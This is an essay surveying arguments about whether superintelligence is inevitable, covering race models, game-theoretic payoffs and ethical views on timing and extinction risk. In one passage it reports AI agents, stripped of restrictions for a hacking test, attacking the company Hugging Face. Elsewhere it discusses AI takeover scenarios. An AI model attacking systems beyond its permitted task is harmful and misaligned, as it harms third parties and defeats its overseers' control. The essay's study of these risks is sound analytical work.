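*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most general argument, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop. Neglecting a field only postpones the result, because tools and knowledge from other fields keep making the neglected problem easier, until even a tiny effort would be enough to solve it. For instance, if a government refused to fund superintelligence, chips for video games and weather forecasts would still get cheaper.

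Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be so difficult that nobody could ever reach it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. Opponents of superintelligence hope for the second possibility, so the conjecture contradicts them but doesn't prove them wrong. Bostrom says people can find the general idea plausible without believing it is strictly true.

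The conjecture could be true even if superintelligence took ten thousand years to arrive. It also concerns what people will be able to do, and Bostrom points out that they may never use a capability they have. He adds that the order in which new technologies arrive may change their effects. That is a reason for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without stopping technology as a whole. Someone who accepts the conjecture can therefore still think it very important to delay superintelligence.

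### A simple recipe and a large reward

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. The technology is worth trillions of dollars a year and has great military value. If one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

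These claims support different conclusions. Amodei suspects that powerful AI became inevitable when humans invented the transistor, or perhaps when they learned to control fire. This implies only that it will be built eventually. The first transistor dates from 1947, and anyone who expected superintelligence soon afterwards would have been wrong by generations. The simplicity of the formula is better evidence that powerful AI will be built soon, because developers don't have to wait for a rare insight. The point about other companies shows only that one company can't stop AI alone.

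Even if the method for building advanced AI is simple, it can still require scarce chips. Amodei's own plan depends on this scarcity. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines for making them, which he thinks would slow those countries for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. But if a shortage of chips can slow some countries, an agreement to limit chips could slow all of them, at least while the most capable systems need so many.

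Amodei answers that nobody could enforce such an agreement or persuade authoritarian governments to join it. He may be right, but this is a judgement about politics, which can change much faster than the method for building AI. By September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for a slower pace and for coordination with China, as Dave Karpf describes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

### Inventions that several people made at once

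Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, go further than Amodei. They argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

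Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think large language models followed this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

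Their second piece of evidence is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met people whose ancestors had lived apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a monarch.

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to make it, and nobody was trying to stop them, so their case is little guide to what happens when most people want to prevent an invention. Looking at simultaneous discoveries also leaves out inventions that people could have made and didn't. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but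 nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Convergence is even weaker evidence about when a technology will be built. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica was. If superintelligence were inevitable only in the sense that writing was, a government could reasonably hope to delay it for many centuries.

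Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held back some technologies. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. They argue that only technologies with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages are impossible to resist, and they think AI is one of them. This distinction is sensible, but it makes their claim much narrower. The claim no longer covers technology in general, and it depends on whether superintelligence would be an advantage to whoever built it. They also accept that delay may be possible, so their argument is mostly that AI will be built eventually, though they write as if the matter were already settled.

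They conclude that people should welcome and hasten full automation. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from someone who mostly agrees that technology shapes society, complains that they argue at length for inevitability but offer only a paragraph and a half of possibilities to show that the result will be good. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism as well and thinks differential technological development is achievable.

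### Rivals who would carry on

The argument politicians use most is that a rival would build superintelligence anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposed a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba. The Chinese company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that America would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

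Grace quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought that unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere, restraint by all the powerful developers would only postpone the danger, because weaker ones would catch up.

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows, even if all of them mean well, because they will disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly judging their system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 89 per cent.

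This is a strong argument against relying on one country or company to abstain, but it doesn't show that rivals would refuse to stop together. As Grace points out, if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Whether either would accept depends on what each expects to gain by building alone and to lose if both build.

### How competition makes developers less careful

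Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens to safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

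Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards each other. They don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when *e* is 1. Another number, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

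Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. It will keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*

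so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, but it gains the same advantage from skipping a safety precaution.

Disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader has to worry about the team just behind. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team could win by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, and this would be worth doing unless the leader had already reduced its own safety to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader would therefore choose a safety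 level of 0.1 and run a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

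However, if ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak and desperate team becomes less likely to win. If ability matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can also be safer when teams know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Secrecy might also help, but it could prevent the trust that an agreement needs. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the model's result could do harm if it encouraged teams to become secretive.

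The model cannot be used to show that a race must happen or that AI is inevitable, because it assumes that every team builds AI and none can decline. It also assumes that losing to a hated rival is as bad as a disaster, and the teams cannot choose to value that outcome differently.

### Is racing rational if the winner dies too?

Grace compares three simple games in which two players can each decline to build. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, building costs the same, but if either player builds, both lose ten units and nobody takes anything. In the third game, there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if anyone builds, and otherwise the ordinary arms race applies. One player's expected results are:

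| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Both therefore build and get −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and is what most people have in mind when they call an AI race inevitable. In the suicide race, each player does better by not building, even if the other builds. In the third game, each player should build if the other does, but has no reason to build otherwise.

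The result depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. With Grace's payoffs, a player whose rival abstains gains by building only if:

9 − 20*d* > 0

This is true when *d* is below 45 per cent. A player whose rival is already building gains by joining in whenever *d* is below 90 per cent. So an AI race is an ordinary arms race if *d* is below 45 per cent, a suicide race if it is above 90 per cent, and a game of copying in between.

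Grace says that she made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of a research project. If a disaster meant losing 100 units instead of 10, a player whose rival abstained would gain by building only if the risk was below about 8 per cent. That greatly strengthens the case for stopping together. But the limit for a player whose rival is already building would stay at 90 per cent, because in this game a second project adds no risk.

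A second project would probably add to the risk of disaster, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If a disaster had a payoff of −100 and joining the race raised its chance from 50 to 60 per cent, a player would expect −61 from joining and −55 from staying out, so it would be better to stay out. Anyone who says "they will build it anyway, so we must" therefore needs to show that their own project won't make the race much more dangerous.

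Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, an AI whose developers had not solved alignment had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 per cent chance of locking in mediocre values. Even when the opponent put everything into speed, the player's best choice was to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of that safety work would also protect the opponent's AI. Grace doesn't think these models are very good, and other settings would favour speed, but they show that the instinct to race can be unreliable.

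She also argues that people can avoid a bad technology without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, and no world government has to forbid it, because people know it would do them no good. If an AI was almost certain to kill its makers, knowing this might be enough to stop them from building it. But many AI makers think the chance of disaster is well below 45 per cent.

### Would states race?

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states. Each can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, or pause, which removes the risk. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much greater than 1. The result also depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible.

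A stripped-down version shows why evenly matched states are the most dangerous. Suppose that the loser gets nothing and that a state racing alone is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause gets:

0.85 − 0.15*C*

This is more than 0.5 if *C* is below about 2.3. But a state so far ahead that it would win even if it paused gets 1 by pausing and at most 0.85 by racing, so it should pause even if *C* is zero.

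The full model has four kinds of outcome. Both states pause if they both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In between, they may both prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

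Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but they acknowledge that the room for one currently looks limited. A state that "pauses" in their model can still reach superintelligence first and win safely, so the choice is closer to one between careful and careless development. The model gives states good reasons to be careful, but weaker reasons to give up superintelligence altogether.

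*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. America could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand what was happening, which contradicts the assumption; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if China thought it could win the race, which means that America might lose.

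The same assumptions make winning the race dangerous. A machine that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever gave it orders would have more power at home than any constitution was designed to restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma and think states could escape it by checking that nobody was running a superintelligence project.

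This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for military dominance. It works less well against a government that expects AI to bring wealth and gradual military improvement, because such a government might reach superintelligence without seeing itself as racing for it. The conclusion also depends on leaders understanding the danger. During the Cold War, some people said "better dead than Red", and a leader who felt that way about AI would not have the preferences that make restraint rational.

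Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders understand the race to build superintelligence. They describe three risks: a rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may lead to war, and everyone may lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack early, since politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to risk nuclear war over it. But those politicians are also unlikely to worry about losing control.

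They also question whether the two countries are racing. China doesn't publicly appear to be trying to beat America to superintelligence. America has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in a race for survival. Alibaba's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but that is weak evidence of a national programme.

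### Can believing it make it true?

Talk of a race could start one if states are not yet racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

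Grace's third game shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the probability one player assigns to the other building. Building then gives an expected result of −1 − 5*q* and abstaining gives −10*q*, so building is better whenever *q* is above 20 per cent. Two players who would both be content to abstain will therefore both build if each thinks there is even a 25 per cent chance that the other will. Each will then see the other building and conclude that the fear was justified.

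The effect has limits. If the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, a player in Grace's game gains by building, whatever it believes about its rival. Nor can belief make an impossible machine possible. Between those extremes, a forecast that everyone will race helps cause the race. A small example is the essay by Barnett and colleagues, which ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and "accelerate the inevitable".

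Karpf has a simpler objection to inevitability. He says "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change what makes money. This is a good answer to the claim that large rewards make AI unstoppable, because governments help determine how large those rewards are. A company that had to pay for all the damage its systems caused might find superintelligence a much less attractive investment. It is a weaker answer to the argument that rivals will build AI anyway, since American regulators can't change what is profitable in China.

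### What if nobody can build it?

All these arguments depend on superintelligence being possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build it. He thinks that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Companies answer that their models will work out the missing ideas by improving themselves. Newport calls this a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details.

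Newport is right that nobody has shown superintelligence to be possible. But developers have repeatedly built systems with abilities they could not have designed by hand, so not knowing how to build something is a weaker objection in AI than in bridge-building. Progress in 2026 has also weakened the case for his confidence. In January, Amodei cited an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person about four hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra performed almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering, which they think is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself.

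This means that self-improvement is no longer only hypothetical, and that a government would be unwise to rely on superintelligence being impossible. It doesn't prove that AI will greatly exceed the best humans at almost everything. If Newport is right about the language-model companies, the forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon are wrong, but it could still arrive later if someone finds the missing ideas.

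Newport also thinks the pursuit of superintelligence does harm whether or not anyone succeeds. People who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for OpenAI's experiments in the summer of 2026, in which the company removed restrictions from AI agents so that they would do well on a hacking test, and the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He would rather companies built useful products, and he points out that many impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models. A government that agreed with him would give up very little by banning attempts to build superintelligence, provided it could write the ban to exclude those other systems.

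## Whose interests count when extinction is weighed against benefit

Two people can agree about how dangerous superintelligence is, how quickly researchers are making it safer and how many deaths it could prevent, but still disagree about when to build it. Suppose they both think that launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk of human extinction, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For someone who cares only about people alive now, the basic formula in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of about eight months. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live could reasonably want to wait 160 years.

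### A second of delay and a percentage point of risk

The case for the longer wait also comes from Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by being slow to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support this many simulated people at a time:

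10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lived for a century, every century of delay would mean the loss of 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also counted biological humans. With 10 billion of them around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, at least for a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should bring about the greatest total well-being. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care about safety instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a sliver of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If every year of that future is equally valuable, then:

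longest worthwhile delay = reduction in risk × length of the future

If the future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years (Bostrom says "over 10 million years"). A delay of one year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. The 160-year wait follows from the same rule, because by then the risk in the example would be about one in a hundred million, and another year of safety work would lower it by only about one in a billion.

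The argument supports almost any delay, but it doesn't support giving up superintelligence forever. If people could never settle other star systems without superintelligence, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe, nearly as bad as extinction on this view.

The argument works only if the future is safe as well as long. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last only about 1,000 years, and a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would be worth a delay of 10 years instead of 10 million. *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, an account of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues more generally that high risk reduces the value of later centuries because humanity is less likely to reach them. Preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable only if the danger is mostly temporary. That might be true if people spread to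 many star systems, since a single disaster could no longer kill them all, and anyone who relies on Bostrom's enormous numbers has to assume something like this.

### Why Bostrom's two papers disagree

*Astronomical Waste* also considers what would follow if only existing people counted. If none of them would live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this loss was in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't automatically come first.

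He then argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of anyone now alive surviving to enjoy a settled universe below, say, 1 per cent. Those who lived long enough might gain billions of years of life and far greater mental powers. Someone who cares only about existing people must therefore balance the risk that they die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them, and should give more weight to speed than a utilitarian who also counts future people.

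*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyzes that trade-off in detail, with a smaller reward of 1,400 years. The two papers' conclusions differ because they are based on the interests of different people.

One reason to leave out future people, even though they will be as real as we are, is that our choices determine who they will be. If humanity put off superintelligence for ten years, different couples would meet and conceive different children, and after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without the delay. So someone born after an early launch could hardly complain that a later one would have been better for them.

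Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* illustrates the person-affecting view with a button that would create a woman, Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Nobody else would be affected. If you don't press the button, there is no Eve to complain, so on this view you have done nothing wrong. Many people who accept this still think it would be wrong to create someone whose whole life was agony, because that person would exist and have a complaint. Their view therefore gives possible people some weight, but mainly as a reason against futures full of suffering.

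*A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that we are required to create people who would have good lives, if all else is equal. This has less alarming consequences for family life than it first seems to, because parents give up a great deal to raise children, so all else is seldom equal for a couple deciding whether to have one. If the argument succeeds, the happiness of future generations probably gives us an extra reason to prevent extinction. The argument doesn't establish how strong that reason is, and the strength matters. If each possible life had even a millionth of the weight of an existing one, 10³⁸ possible lives would still outweigh everything else.

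### Danger that builds up while people wait

The example with the 160-year wait assumes that nothing else could kill humanity in the meantime. In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model without that assumption. In it, humanity faces a background risk of extinction every year, from causes such as nuclear war and engineered disease, and can launch a superintelligence at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe and achieves its full potential. If it isn't, everyone dies. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

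The chance of a good ending is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it improves the second chance by a larger proportion than it reduces the first. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year. When the launch risk is 20 per cent, a year's work raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of 2.5 per cent, which is easily worth a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. When the launch risk is 1 per cent, a year's work raises the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 per cent. That gain roughly equals the background risk, so it is time to launch. In general:

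risk at launch = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

*h* is the yearly background risk and *r* is the speed of safety progress, as in Bostrom's formula. With these numbers, a starting risk of 20 per cent would mean waiting about 29 years.

Binder's formula is almost the same as Bostrom's. They differ mainly in that Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an average person dies, which he takes to be 2.5 per cent. Putting 2.5 per cent into Binder's formula raises the acceptable risk from about 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. The acceptable risk can therefore differ almost twentyfold between the two models, even with the same assumptions about the dangers of AI and the speed of safety research.

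By the same formula, the people who control AI might launch it too early. A government that thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent if it cared only about its own survival. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 12 per cent to 8, the government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to keep waiting.

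Binder's model implies that humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, because without it something else is certain to kill everyone in the end. This conclusion relies heavily on the risk staying above that level. If better treaties and vaccines kept reducing the risk, humanity might survive indefinitely without superintelligence. The model also leaves out any future worse than extinction, and the lives of people who die while waiting matter in it only as a means to the good ending.

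### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones starts with money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long humanity should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. In his simple model, people should keep running it as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

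American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about six times yearly consumption. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five times, which they have already passed, so they should never switch it on. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent.

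The length of the run depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones represents this with a number γ, the symbol Bostrom uses for caution about years of life. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, Jones finds:

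| γ | Time running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The ceiling explains why the acceptable risk is so low in the middle and bottom rows. When γ is 2, the average American's well-being is 6 on Jones's scale, and the ceiling is 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore raise well-being by only a sixth, enough to justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Jones's fuller model lowers the maximum to about 7 per cent, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually provide much of the same benefit without AI.

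People with less money have more to gain. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should be willing to start the AI at a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the average American. A rich country and a poor one could therefore accept the same forecast and want different policies. But extinction would kill the citizens of both, so a poor country that started the AI would also be imposing the risk on the rich one.

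Longer lives change the results much more than wealth does. In the fuller model, society chooses once between using AI and never using it, and AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
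| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

A second car is worth less to most people than their first, but a second century of life could be worth about as much as the first if they stayed healthy. Extinction also takes away years of life, so the gain from longer lives and the loss from extinction are in the same units, and making people richer doesn't shrink one relative to the other. Someone who thinks AI will mainly produce more goods should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

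Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, those who care a lot about the distant future should accept less extinction risk, because they have more to lose. If AI also halves death rates, the risk they should accept rises above 90 per cent in one of his examples. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, since Jones counts future generations too.

The two results are compatible because Jones's society can't wait. It must use AI now or never, and forgoing it would deprive every later generation of longer lives. In his simple example, doubling everyone's lifespan also doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a 50 per cent risk of extinction breaks even. Bostrom's utilitarian could accept that gamble too if there were no other chance, but would much rather spend a century making it safer. Jones says calculations like his apply once further delay can no longer reduce the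 risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow a pause, and a correction to the paper's code in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Would an AI takeover be a total loss?

Binder and Jones assume that failure kills everyone and give it a value of zero. The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that a machine with no concern for people might still keep them alive, as a rational autocrat would. If it wanted what humans produce and expected to be around for a long time, it would gain more by taking part of their output every year than by taking everything once. The argument depends on humans continuing to produce something that the machine couldn't make more cheaply itself, which seems doubtful for a superintelligence. But if Thompson is right, people who count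 only the welfare of those now alive should consider a takeover much less bad than extinction. On the impersonal view, a takeover could be nearly as bad as extinction, because humanity would lose most of its future.

Humans might instead die out while machines carry on. On the succession view, this need not be a loss. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as our descendants, who would inherit human culture and take it further than bodies and brains like ours could. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy if their children outlive and surpass them.

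The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we have a strong moral reason to leave a much better world to future generations if we would sacrifice comparatively little to do so. People may one day be able to design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives, and humans would compete with them for the planet's resources. Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. People could do this without killing anyone, by no longer having children.

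Someone who holds a person-affecting view can reject the argument at the start, because creating a happier being in place of a less happy one benefits nobody. A utilitarian will find it harder to resist, but even then Shiller's third step looks weak. If 10¹³ stars are within reach, machines could leave the solar system to humans and give up only a tiny fraction of what they could have.

The succession view also does not generally justify building a superintelligence with the wrong aims. On this view, successors have value if they have good lives, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a machine built in a hurry might feel nothing. But the view can reduce the expected loss from human extinction. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that machines replace humans, and a 50 per cent chance that those machines would live as well as humans would have. On the impersonal view, that is about as bad as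 a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. For people alive today who would die in the process, the risk of death is still 20 per cent.

### What exactly would be bad about extinction?

In a 2025 article, the philosopher Émile Torres considers whether it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. Almost everybody agrees that it would, but Torres shows that their reasons differ and lead them to different conclusions about other cases. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead.

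On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible because it would have the most victims, but the absence of later generations would not make it any worse. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is also bad, and perhaps far worse than the deaths. Derek Parfit, who made this idea famous, held that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better because it would be free of human misery or of human damage to nature, though most oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

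Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone that having children is wrong. Humanity dies out peacefully over about 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would see nothing bad in this, and a pro-extinctionist would be pleased. Someone with a further-loss view would consider it an immense tragedy even though nobody died early.

Whether a superintelligence could make up for the further loss depends on what that loss is. For utilitarians it is mainly the happiness of people who will never exist. Others would regret the end of art and friendship, or the abandonment of work that takes many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. A superintelligence might finish the scientific work, but it is much less clear that it could continue human friendship, so someone who valued friendship most would have little reason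 to welcome Moravec's mind children.

Torres warns that people who agree on preventing "human extinction" may want different things. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. Under that definition, a machine could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, so an agreement to protect "humanity" from AI might not protect people's children.

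Torres mostly holds an equivalence view and doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone, but thinks that so many deaths would be horrifying enough to justify great efforts to prevent them. People who knew that everyone they loved was about to die, and that nobody would remember them, might also suffer in ways that the victims of smaller disasters don't. An equivalence view therefore gives strong reasons to avoid a violent extinction. But it doesn't count the loss of the enormous number of possible future lives that *Astronomical Waste* does, which makes it easier to argue that the lives superintelligence could save are worth some risk.

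In Jones's models, as in Bostrom's go/no-go model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and on a further-loss view those people are right.

### Risking people's lives without asking them

All these calculations add up gains and losses across people, and some critics think no such total could justify a launch. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who finds a bridge starting to lift and asks the passenger whether to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and the two family members in the back seat.

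The example gives less support to a principle about consent than it seems to, because the jump is a bad bet even without one. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent risk of death takes away about five months of life on average, a large loss in exchange for five minutes. A better test is a gamble that would benefit the person who refuses it, like the heart operation in Bostrom's comparison. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many years the operation would probably add. If the same rule applies to superintelligence, raising everyone's life expectancy isn't enough to justify launching it.

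People impose small risks on each other without asking, as when airliners fly over houses. This can be justified because the risk to each resident is minute and most residents benefit from air travel. Neither reason clearly justifies launching an AI with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the risk would be enormous and many people would be better off if the builders waited.

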